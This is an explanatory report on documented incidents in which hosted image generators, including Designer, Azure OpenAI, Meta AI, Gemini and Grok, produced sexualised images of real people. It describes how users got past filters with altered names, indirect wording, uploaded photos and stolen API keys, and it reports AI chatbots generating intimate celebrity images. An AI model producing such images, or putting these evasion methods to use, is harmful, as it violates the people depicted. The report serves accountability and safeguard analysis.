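# How commercial image generators were circumvented in public incidents

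## How image services enforce their limits, and how those limits can fail

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description or changes a picture that the user supplies. Many people use generators hosted on the provider's computers, which lets the provider check both the request and the result before the user receives anything. The large providers forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent. Since 2024, journalists, researchers and litigants have documented well-known services producing such images anyway. The services are Microsoft Designer, a consumer design tool; Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses; Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook and Instagram; Google's Gemini; OpenAI's ChatGPT; and Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI (SpaceXAI in reports from mid-2026) runs inside the social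 network X.

Image services produce so many images that even rare failures matter. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that the company's products generate 4 billion images a week. If one in a million broke the rule on sexual images, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would be 4,000 a week from one company.

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. One way to make it is nudification, which means altering a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of minors, which many legal systems prohibit even when it is synthetic. The harm from most misuse of image generators depends on how the picture is used, since a fake photograph of a politician may be satire or fraud. *Generative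 AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and its sister unit Jigsaw, treats sexual images of real people and of minors separately because making them generally breaks a provider's policy, however they are used. A provider can therefore, in principle, act when the image is generated, without guessing the user's purpose.

### One request, from the rules to the finished picture

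A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a service from producing what its rules forbid. Providers use several together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, describes one provider's safeguards fairly fully. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, safeguards and safety tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a newer one, for Images 2.6.) Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks it to change the colleague's clothes.

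Users of OpenAI's services agree to its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, which ban non-consensual intimate content, the sexualisation of anyone under 18, and uses of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The policies also ban circumventing the safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", so a reporter who tests ChatGPT's filters without permission breaks the rules too. Offenders may lose access, and can appeal. The image rules that OpenAI had in place in July 2025 were stricter about photographs, and banned editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Software has no good way to check this, because nothing in a photograph shows whether the person agreed to the edit. A filter has to rely on something else, such as how sexual the resulting picture would be.

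In ChatGPT, a chat model receives the user's request and passes it to an image generation tool. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described the chat model as a "first line of defense" because its safety training lets it decline to start the image process. In the September 2026 system, OpenAI also uses language models to check the request against its policies before sending it to the image model. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI trained that model's "thinking" mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, as an alternative to refusing it.

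A request that gets this far reaches a prompt filter, which checks the user's text and any uploaded picture before an image is generated. For example, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that other companies can build into their products. It returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The provider has to choose a cut-off score for blocking requests, and any cut-off will let some forbidden requests through and block some legitimate ones. OpenAI measured both errors in its 2025 tests and found that the chat model's refusals let fewer forbidden images through but also blocked more legitimate requests.

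A user can upload a harmless portrait of a colleague with text that is also harmless by itself, but the two together can form a request that the rules forbid. The September system therefore analyses pictures and text in combination to catch malicious edits. To protect children, OpenAI also compares files with libraries of known abuse material by hash matching (comparing short digital fingerprints) and runs a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into categories, to find material that is not yet in any library. When it launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, the company did not allow any edits to realistic photographs of children, and it tuned the relevant classifier to treat doubtful cases as children.

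If a request passes the earlier checks, the model generates the image. OpenAI filters explicit material out of the training data, which makes the model less likely to produce it, though the company claims only that this helps to "prevent or reduce" the material's use. An output filter then examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI uses one safety model, which it calls a monitor, to check both the inputs to the image tool and the output, and blocks the image if the monitor finds a violation. The output filter is the layer best placed to catch a misleading request, because the image has to show what the user wanted, however the request was phrased.

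Developers measure this stack in two ways that are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of forbidden images that the filters catch. The unsafe-output rate is the share of test prompts that end with a forbidden image shown to the user. For example, if 1,000 test prompts lead a model to make 200 forbidden images and the filters stop 190, recall is 95%, but the unsafe-output rate is only 1%, because the ten images that get through are counted against all 1,000 prompts. A model that seldom makes forbidden images can therefore have a very low unsafe-output rate even if its filters miss a fairly large share of them.

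Some safeguards work only after the user has the picture. Providers review use over time and close accounts. The September card describes account suspension only for biological misuse; for sexual images, the threat of losing access comes from the usage policies. OpenAI also attaches provenance metadata, a signed record in the image file identifying the service that made it, using the C2PA industry standard. A screenshot does not keep this record, and OpenAI now adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is in the image itself. Both marks help a victim or a court trace an image later, but they don't prevent anyone from making it.

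### Four kinds of failure

A sexual or sexualised image of a real person can come out of a service like this by any of four routes:

- A user words the request indirectly, or alters it, so that the filters fail to recognise it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, which drew on an investigation by the magazine WIRED, described Grok users who avoided explicit terms for this reason.
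- A user gets in with someone else's credentials, such as a stolen API key. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use a hosted service and charges the use to that customer, so account monitoring points at the wrong party.
- The request falls inside what the rules or the filters allow. A service may block nudity and still agree to put a stranger into revealing clothing.
- The provider offers a permissive mode on purpose.

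In the strict sense, circumvention means obtaining forbidden output by getting around a safeguard. Only evasion and the use of stolen credentials fit this definition. A user doesn't get around a safeguard when the service grants a request that its filters were never set to stop.

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok's limits on X seem not to have covered some sexualized edits of real people's images. KEYT reported that many of the early requests simply asked Grok to put people in bikinis. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, also described Grok granting requests to put people into revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that after the outcry, X announced that Grok's account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This seems to have been a new limit, since the announcement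 would have been odd if the old limits had already covered such edits and users had merely evaded them.

Providers set their own limits and change them. OpenAI's older DALL·E models used technical measures intended to block any image of a public figure. In March 2025 the company dropped that approach, allowed images of adult public figures by default, and let those who objected opt out. It kept its ban on sexual deepfakes. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post on the blog reservoirsamples by OpenAI's then head of model behaviour, defended the new approach with a colleague's remark that the safest model would refuse everything, but that is not what models are for. That position is reasonable, but it means the output filter now has to distinguish acceptable pictures of a celebrity from unacceptable ones, whereas the service previously tried to block them all.

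A permissive mode makes filtering even harder. xAI gave Grok's image feature a "spicy" setting, and IBTimes UK reported that Musk has said Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. Recognising nudity is a fairly well-defined task, but under xAI's policy the filter must also determine whether the person is imaginary and whether they are an adult, from a picture that may look much the same either way. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company that draws no hard line ends up with "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

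Public reports often call all four failures a "jailbreak" or a "loophole". The word "jailbreak" fits in Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), which used it for a prompt that evaded Grok's limits by drawing out forbidden images without explicitly requesting them. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a January 2026 post from Grok's own account that blamed "lapses in safeguards". That phrase is less helpful, because a good part of the trouble at the time came from requests the service allowed. The label matters because the remedies differ. Better filters may stop evasion, while stolen keys call for better account security and perhaps a lawsuit. If the service allowed the request, only a change of policy will help.

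The best early count suggests that attacks on the systems themselves were the smaller part of misuse. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine in ten, people exploited what a tool could already do, and in the rest they attacked the tool. Most of the attacks were research demonstrations, and only two were real-world instances. The count is weaker evidence about image services than it appears, because it also covers text, audio and video, and it classes non-consensual intimate imagery as exploitation even though such imagery usually breaks the provider's rules. Marchal and colleagues also warned that jailbreaks may happen without publicity. Most of their cases involved text prompts alone, and they expected tools that accept pictures to bring new patterns of misuse. Two years later, users on X gave Grok other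 people's photographs.

### Hosted services, downloadable models and nudification apps

All the cases below involve hosted services with stated rules. Grok is included despite its permissive modes because xAI hosts it and, in its terms of service, bans using it to cause harm.

When someone runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer, no provider sees the requests or checks the pictures, and there is no account to close. If the developer shipped a filter with the model, the user can usually remove it. People can still ask whether the developer should have released the model, or what the sites that distribute modified versions owe to the people depicted, but there is no provider whose speed in repairing a filter can be judged.

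Purpose-built nudification apps, the first of which appeared around 2019, fall outside the scope for nearly the opposite reason: they have an operator, but the operator wants the forbidden result. These apps are built to undress people in photographs, so doing it is not a failure, and the useful questions about them concern the law, app stores and payment companies. The distinction between these apps and general services is less clear in practice. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis in which X, a general social network, had become a top site for non-consensually undressed images.

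### The kinds of evidence

Sources on these failures vary widely in quality. Press investigations usually come first and show that a failure happened and roughly how. They are poor guides to how common such failures are because, as Marchal and colleagues point out, news outlets favour sensational cases. Court filings can give more detail, since a company that sues has access to its own logs. But a complaint is one side's account, and a court may never test it if the case settles or ends by default.

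Only counts of public output give a sense of scale, and they exist mainly for Grok, which posts its replies publicly on X. The counts depend on how each counter defines "sexualised". *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, while *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (OECD, 2026) gives about 3 million sexualised images in all.

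Reporters and security researchers also test services by sending a set of requests and recording which ones the service grants. These tests are small, and the services change without notice. When Reuters repeated a test of Grok and got a lower rate of sexualised images, it could not determine whether xAI had changed something or the difference was due to chance. Studies of user forums show what people try and how they react when a provider closes a gap. However, these studies miss people who don't post, and those who do are presumably not typical of everyone who gets around the limits.

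Developers' own tests are the most systematic evidence, with thousands of prompts and a published method. OpenAI wrote its test prompts to provoke violations, and cautions that the results do not show how often such prompts arise in ordinary use. The results apply to a fixed set of prompts and the safeguards in place at the time, whereas a user who is refused can try a different prompt.

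## Press investigations: Microsoft Designer, Meta AI, Gemini and ChatGPT

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that by January 2024 users of the anonymous message board 4chan had spent weeks holding daily competitions to find wordings that would get past the filters of popular image services. The targets included Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL·E, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024). Journalists began looking into the activity when the pictures started to spread.

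### Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images

On Wednesday 24 January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. The most-viewed post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to The Verge's figures, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million views in 19 hours, and a Guardian article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 632* reported 47 million. The outlets may have looked at different posts or at different times. X suspended the account that posted the images and then blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days.

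404 Media, a technology news site, found that someone had posted the same pictures a day earlier in a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women. Members of the group recommended Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model, and shared ways to make it generate forbidden pictures. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*, which summarises 404 Media's findings, adds that a 4chan thread containing the images also included instructions for Designer. The tool was free, so nobody needed stolen credentials like those later used to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

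The users either altered a celebrity's name slightly or described a sexual scene without using sexual words. Both techniques work against a prompt filter that looks for particular names and terms, because the image model can still generate the intended person or scene from the reworded prompt. When 404 Media's reporters tested this, Designer refused to make a picture of a well-known actress under her ordinary name but produced suggestive pictures of her once they altered it. Because the techniques evade the filter, they count as circumvention in the strict sense.

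A misspelled name in a prompt does not make the resulting picture any less explicit, so it should not have helped an image pass Designer's output filter, which checks finished pictures. If Designer did make the Swift images, the filter either missed them or allowed more than Microsoft's rules did.

In its first statements, Microsoft did not identify where the images came from. It told GeekWire that their origin was "currently unclear", that it was investigating, and that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". On Friday 26 January it sent 404 Media a statement citing its code of conduct, which bans adult and non-consensual intimate content, and warning that users who repeatedly tried to make such content might lose access. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reports that Microsoft said it had tried and failed to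 reproduce the images with its own tools. Microsoft also said that its filters for explicit content had been running and that it had found "no evidence that they were bypassed so far", but that it had still tightened its text filtering.

On Monday 29 January, 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Designer had new protections. Platformer had written some days earlier that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story spreading widely. Both accounts can be right if Microsoft first blocked a few words and then tightened the filter more broadly, but neither the company nor the reporters described the order of events.

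The best evidence that the change worked is 404 Media's own check, in which the known techniques no longer produced the pictures. Neowin reports that members of the Telegram group had begun looking for other AI services to exploit, which is consistent with Designer no longer giving them what they wanted. But some 4chan users said they had already found new ways around the restrictions on Designer and on the image tool in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Nobody seems to have checked these claims. Microsoft likely closed the routes that the press had described, but whether it closed any others is unknown.

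The fix was also limited because a filter that works from names can protect only the people on its list. VentureBeat cited Neil Turkewitz, a former recording industry executive and critic of AI, who objected that the changes might still allow deepfakes of less famous people. Graphika analyst Cristina López G. pointed out that Swift was not the public figure this 4chan community targeted most often, and she thought the same thing could happen to schoolchildren.

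### How firm is the attribution to Designer?

News coverage soon treated it as settled that Designer had made the Swift images. Columbia Journalism Review, for instance, reported this as fact, citing 404 Media. 404 Media's headline made the same claim, but its article said only that the images came from 4chan and from a Telegram channel where people were using Designer to make pictures of celebrities. This leaves open which tool made the Swift images. An earlier 404 Media report had described Designer only as at least one of the tools the group used.

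SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) was among the few reports to express doubt at the time. It pointed out that 404 Media was the only source for the Telegram claim and that other outlets had repeated it without confirmation. SiliconANGLE also found it odd that nobody on 4chan was claiming responsibility, since the board's users like to boast. The AI Incident Database has 31 reports on the case, but if most of them draw on the same investigation, they add little to it.

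Some support came from other sources. The researcher Ben Decker told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that people on anonymous message boards had been discussing how to get around moderation, especially Designer's. About a week later, Graphika traced the Swift images to the 4chan competitions, where CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* says they "likely" began. Graphika's finding is reasonably good evidence against SiliconANGLE's doubt about 4chan, but weaker evidence of which tool was used, because the competitors were attacking several services at once, including Bing Image Creator.

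Other evidence is weaker than it looks. NBC noted that the images carried the watermark of an old website that publishes fake celebrity nudes, but the watermark only shows who published a file, and the site could have taken the images from anyone. OpenAI denied that anyone had made the images with ChatGPT or through its API (which lets other companies' software use its models), but this denial does not cover Microsoft's products, which ran the same model. Microsoft's failure to reproduce the images also proves little, because the result depends on which prompts its staff tried and whether they tried them before or after the company tightened the filter.

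404 Media's own test is good evidence that the technique worked, but it produced suggestive pictures, while the ones on X were explicit. It is well established that users could get Designer to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. Designer probably made the pictures that spread on X, but nobody has published proof. Microsoft was in the best position to settle the question from its records, but DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reports that the company's continuing investigation had been unable to confirm it either way.

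### Shane Jones's warning about DALL·E 3

Microsoft had reason to expect this kind of abuse. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) described how 4chan users began using Bing's Image Creator within days of its switch to DALL·E 3, helped by a guide to making hateful pictures with it. That abuse was mostly political and racist, but it involved the same method of forum users sharing what worked.

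On 1 December 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, told his managers that he had found a vulnerability in DALL·E 3 that let users bypass its safeguards and make violent and explicit images. They told him to report it through Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. GeekWire published the reply that Jones says he received later that day. In it, the team that ran the system wrote that it monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that his report did not seem to involve either. The team suggested that he try OpenAI's website and closed the case.

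Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December and says he heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain later. Jones deleted it. He says he asked for the explanation repeatedly for a month and never got it. On 30 January 2024, six days after the Swift images spread, he wrote to Washington state's attorney general and three members of Congress, and described the images as an example of the abuse he had been worried about.

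Microsoft and OpenAI both rejected Jones's technical claim. Microsoft said it had investigated and his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. It later added that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and had reached the same conclusion about its own systems. Jones replied that, as of that evening, nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns.

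The public accounts do not describe the technique, so an outsider cannot easily tell who was right. The two sides may not have contradicted each other. Jones was writing about a weakness in the model, and an output filter could still catch the forbidden pictures a weak model produces. The companies said only that nobody had *bypassed* the filters, the same word Microsoft used in its statement about the Swift images. A filter can work as designed and still pass pictures it should stop.

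Nothing in the public record connects Jones's technique with the altered names that 4chan users relied on, so his warning does not show that Microsoft knew of that gap. The handling of his report is more damaging, because the incident team seems to have looked for attacks on Microsoft's network and accounts, and to have had no process for complaints that a Microsoft product was making harmful pictures.

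In March 2024, Jones took his complaints to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter and that he had also met Senate staff. He told the FTC that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the image tool, by then called Copilot Designer, from public use until it had better safeguards. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* quotes him as saying that the company refused. According to Neowin, Microsoft blocked some more text prompts a few days after he renewed his complaints. This was another fix to the prompt filter, which users had been bypassing by changing a few letters.

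### Meta AI's celebrity chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters found that some of Meta's chatbots would produce intimate pictures of celebrities when a tester simply asked, whereas Designer's users had to disguise their requests. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* describes dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of stars including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had built many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two Taylor Swift "parodies".

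Over several weeks of testing by Reuters, the chatbots often insisted they were the real celebrities and routinely made sexual advances. When asked for intimate pictures of themselves, the chatbots imitating adults produced photorealistic images of the celebrities in bathtubs or lingerie. Outside its own tests, Reuters also found pictures of Hathaway that a user had made with Meta's tools and shared publicly. A spokesman for Hathaway said she knew about such images and was considering how to respond.

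Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company's AI tools should not have made intimate images of the famous adults. He said Meta permits pictures of public figures but its policies are meant to prohibit "nude, intimate or sexually suggestive imagery", and he attributed the lingerie pictures to a failure to enforce those policies. Reuters had also found public chatbots of child celebrities, and Stone said the tools should not have made any pictures of those children.

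Meta agreed that the images broke its rules, so this case has none of the uncertainty about attribution that surrounds Designer. The failure was also different, because the filters allowed a request that the written policy forbade and the testers did not get around a safeguard. The design of the chatbots may have made this more likely. If a tester asks a chatbot for a picture of "yourself", a filter that looks for names in the user's message would find nothing. This is a guess, as neither Meta nor Reuters explained which check had failed.

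Meta bans "direct impersonation", but Stone said the celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found some that had no label. Labelling a chatbot as a parody does not change whether its pictures are intimate, and the policy Stone quoted on intimate pictures contained no exception for parody.

Meta removed the employee's chatbots soon after Reuters began trying them. Stone said they had been part of product testing, although data shown by the chatbots indicated that users had interacted with her chatbots more than 10 million times. That figure covers every kind of interaction and includes characters who were not celebrities, so it is a poor measure of how many intimate pictures users made. Shortly before Reuters published, Meta also deleted about a dozen of the celebrity chatbots, some with the parody label and some without, and Stone declined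 to comment on the deletions. Deleting a chatbot removes one way to request images but does not necessarily change what the image tool will make, and Reuters did not report any change to the filters.

Reuters also tried Grok and found that it would produce pictures of celebrities in their underwear. xAI did not respond to a request for comment. About four months later, similar output on X became an international scandal.

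### Clothed photographs in Gemini and ChatGPT

*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) recounts a December 2025 WIRED report that users of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had been uploading photographs of fully clothed women and turning them into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. The women were not necessarily famous, which makes them harder to protect than celebrities, whose names a provider can list and whose faces a model may recognize. In one Reddit discussion, whose title boasted of how easy it was to get sexual images from Gemini, users exchanged prompts and techniques. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked the others to undress her and put her in a bikini. Another replied with the finished deepfake.

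WIRED then ran what Mwende calls limited tests and found that basic requests in plain English were enough to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. If a plain request works, either the provider has decided to allow that kind of picture or its filter does not recognise it as forbidden, whereas having to misspell a name shows that the provider has at least tried to block the request.

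Google's and OpenAI's replies suggest that the companies differed on this. Google said that it has clear policies against using its tools to generate "sexually explicit content" and that it continually updates the tools to reflect them. A picture of a woman in a bikini is arguably not sexually explicit, so the reply left it unclear whether the pictures broke Google's rules. OpenAI said that earlier in 2025 it had loosened some of its guardrails on adult bodies in non-sexual situations. It also said that its usage policy forbids altering another person's likeness without consent, and that it takes action against people who make explicit deepfakes, including banning their accounts.

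OpenAI's written rule depended on consent, but its filters checked how sexual the picture was, so a bikini edit made without consent could break the rule and still pass the filters. A woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it and a man who wants to undress a colleague may upload similar photographs and get similar results. When OpenAI relaxed its limits on bodies in non-sexual settings, it presumably helped people like the shopper, but it also made abuse easier. In its reply, OpenAI pointed to account bans for explicit deepfakes, but many of the bikini pictures would probably not have counted as explicit.

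Reddit classified the behaviour most readily. Its spokesperson said the site's rules prohibit non-consensual intimate media, "including the behavior in question". After WIRED alerted it, Reddit removed the request and the resulting image and banned the forum where the discussion took place. Reddit also had more context than an image filter does, since the thread showed a stranger's photograph together with a public request to undress her. In the replies Mwende reports, neither AI company promised a new limit.

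US senators noticed the same gap. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), sent in January, covered "non-nude" edits, such as altered clothing, changes to body shape, and "virtual undressing" that stops short of explicit nudity. The senators asked companies for their rules on manipulated and sexually suggestive media, including their internal guidance for moderators. Requesting the internal guidance was sensible because, as the Meta and OpenAI cases show, a company's systems can let through what its public policy forbids.

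Uploaded photographs also weaken the filters. A reporter for Digital Camera World found that Gemini refused to make deepfakes of people until it was given a photograph. A photograph identifies the person without a name in the text. The altered spellings in Designer worked in much the same way, and the characters in Meta's chatbots may have too. A provider can reduce the problem by checking text and picture together, as OpenAI now says it does. Google told Digital Camera World that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", especially in response to challenging prompts, but this request needed only an attached photo. Columbia Journalism Review had described Gemini as, until recently, one of the most restrictive chatbots.

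Providers can ask for consent in advance instead of guessing about it. OpenAI's video app Sora let people register their own likeness, called a cameo, and according to Columbia Journalism Review's account of the tests, the app did not produce videos of a person unless the user tagged that person's cameo. OpenAI said Sora's rules were stricter than ChatGPT's because of the particular risks of hyperrealistic video and audio. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, still made some on Sora within a day of its release, using more sophisticated methods. It had to get around a much stronger barrier than the people in the Reddit thread did.

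IBTimes UK reports that in 2026 WIRED tested several other services with requests for sexualised images of famous women, similar to requests that Grok had granted. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's chatbot Claude refused all of them. Gemini refused one but granted another, and Google declined to comment. The results are mildly encouraging about ChatGPT and Meta AI, but the requests concerned celebrities, so the test does not show whether the services would now refuse to alter a photograph of a private person. Researchers also later found other flaws in ChatGPT.

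### What forum posts can and cannot establish

Much of the evidence on Designer and Gemini began with users' conversations on forums. Such posts are good evidence that a way around the safeguards existed, especially when a reporter then tries it, as 404 Media and WIRED did. They are also often the earliest evidence. Neither provider had announced its problem before the press reported it.

Posted images are very poor evidence of how often a circumvention route worked, because people post the picture they got and rarely mention failed attempts. A single bikini image on Reddit could appear whether Gemini fulfilled every such request or only one in 200, provided the user kept trying. The 4chan competitions make this problem worse because contests select for rare successes. Counting posts does not help much either. Bellingcat found 254 posts on one 4chan board that linked to Bing's Image Creator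 in the first days of October 2023. That count measures the board's interest, since a link does not show whether anyone used the tool or what it produced.

The view counts on X have a similar weakness. The 45 million views show how far one post spread, but a single picture can spread that far whether the service fails constantly or almost never. The reporters' own tests could in principle provide a failure rate, but the published accounts do not give one. Reuters does not say how many pictures its testers requested or how many requests Meta's chatbots refused, and WIRED ran few tests. Only the providers can see all the requests, including the refused ones, and Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI did not give the press a figure in any of these cases.

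## Court filings: stolen accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service

In one case, a provider used its own records to describe misuse publicly. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. It accused the members of using stolen API keys to make thousands of forbidden images with OpenAI's DALL·E model on Azure OpenAI Service, including sexual images of celebrities. Almost everything known about the group comes from the company, and the fullest source is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

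### From a stolen key to a lawsuit

According to an account Microsoft published in May 2025, the case began in July 2024. Phillip Misner, who heads the company's response team for AI incidents, learned that someone had stolen a customer's key and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key. More stolen keys then turned up on an anonymous message board known for hateful material, and the company began a wider security response.

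The group had keys from several customers, so revoking one did not end the misuse. In the complaint, Microsoft dates the activity from 26 July (a Friday, so probably the day Misner remembers) to at least 17 September. The misuse therefore lasted more than seven weeks after Microsoft first noticed it. Microsoft also says the group would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced the affected customers' credentials.

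Microsoft filed its first complaint on 19 December 2024 in a federal court in Virginia, against ten people it could not yet name. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered essential to the operation. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's docket summary, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Masada announced the suit for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* and wrote that the seized site would help the company learn who ran the operation and how they made money from it.

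The publicity also produced evidence. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that people on the group's channels guessed at the unnamed defendants' identities and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed the amended complaint, which named four people living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* reported that the company had also identified two people, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names because of possible criminal cases. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason but kept the right to sue again. It was then preparing referrals to police in the United States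 and abroad. By May it said it was making those referrals and had notified the victims it knew of.

Nothing public suggests that the suit has reached a judgment. The best evidence is Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the Digital Crimes Unit's cases with entries up to June 2026. The entry on Storm-2139 covers the court order and the seizure but mentions no judgment, arrest or sentence. Other entries report arrests in Nigeria and prison terms in Egypt, so Microsoft would probably have added any conviction in this case. A settlement or a quiet dismissal would be easier to miss.

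### How a customer's key hid the abusers

An Azure API key is a random string of 52 letters and digits, and the service treats any request with a valid key as coming from the customer who owns it.

Microsoft limits Azure OpenAI Service to customers who meet its eligibility criteria and requires them to give accurate names, locations and contact details. Someone using a stolen key bypasses these requirements, and the verified identity Microsoft has on file is that of the legitimate customer.

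The same problem affects how Microsoft responds to abuse. Its software flags harmful prompts and images and considers how often a customer produces them and how severe they are. Employees can review what the software flags. If they confirm a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. When the key is stolen, that email goes to the victim of the theft. Suspending the account would cut off a legitimate business, and a thief with other stolen keys could switch to one of those. The threat of a ban, which providers rely on heavily, is therefore nearly useless against the thief.

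The group also ran a relay server that passed requests to Microsoft and returned the results, so the people requesting images never contacted Microsoft's computers directly. To find them, investigators had to trace the requests back through both the stolen customer account and the relay.

Microsoft's statements about how the group got the keys do not quite match. Its complaint says that the precise manner in which the defendants obtained all the keys "is unknown", though it describes a pattern of systematic theft and says that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data. But in a blog post on the amended complaint, Microsoft said the group had used exposed credentials collected from public sources, and in May 2025 it said customers had left the keys on a public platform. These accounts could both be true if Microsoft traced only some of the keys. The difference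 matters in judging who was careless. Microsoft warns customers about publishing keys by accident, so those who did made a mistake. But the complaint also acknowledges that keys are the default way to sign in to most Azure services, although Microsoft advises a more secure method for serious use.

### Toolmakers, resellers and image makers

Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the relay and a program with a simple screen for requesting images, so that people who could not write code could use a stolen key. Providers adapted these tools and supplied them to others, often with several levels of service and payment. Users typed requests and received the images.

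Microsoft calls this arrangement "hacking-as-a-service". As in other kinds of online crime, specialists sell tools to people with less skill. Taking down the infrastructure these users share affects all of them, so it achieves more than removing one user. That is presumably why Microsoft went after a website first and aimed its suit mainly at the toolmakers and resellers.

Microsoft called the four named defendants the "primary developers" of the tools, but its chart of the network lists three of them as providers. There is also some doubt about whether this was a single network. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes a message to Microsoft's lawyers from someone who said that the people in the original suit "don't even sell anything" and that a different group did. The sender pointed to a chat server offering Azure access for more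 than $100 and claimed that the sellers' relay had over 3,500 users.

The sender may have been protecting friends, and nobody has confirmed the figures, but the complaint gives the message some support. Microsoft says in it that the program for requesting pictures was available to anyone in the world on a public web page, which fits hobbyists sharing software at least as well as it fits a business. The complaint says only this about ties between the defendants: at least two of them were known associates. Microsoft also had a legal reason to present these people as a single organisation, because one of its claims was under the US racketeering law, which required it to allege a continuing enterprise. They may have been a looser collection of people who used and resold each other's tools.

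The amended complaint covers seven unnamed users. Microsoft accuses four of them of making non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, accessed the service without permission but do not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

### Getting past the filters

A stolen key gave the group access, but Azure's filters still checked their requests, so they needed both theft and evasion, two of the routes described earlier. The theft made evasion easier because the customer paid for failed attempts and none of the group's own accounts were at risk.

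Microsoft says the service uses programs trained to recognise harmful content to check both the prompt and the result. They sort material into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. None of the categories concerns consent or identity, but a separate safeguard automatically rewrites every DALL·E prompt before the model receives it, partly to limit depictions of public figures. Microsoft alleges that the group's software tried to stop this rewriting, and that it told users when the service had rejected a prompt, which helped them learn what the filters would accept.

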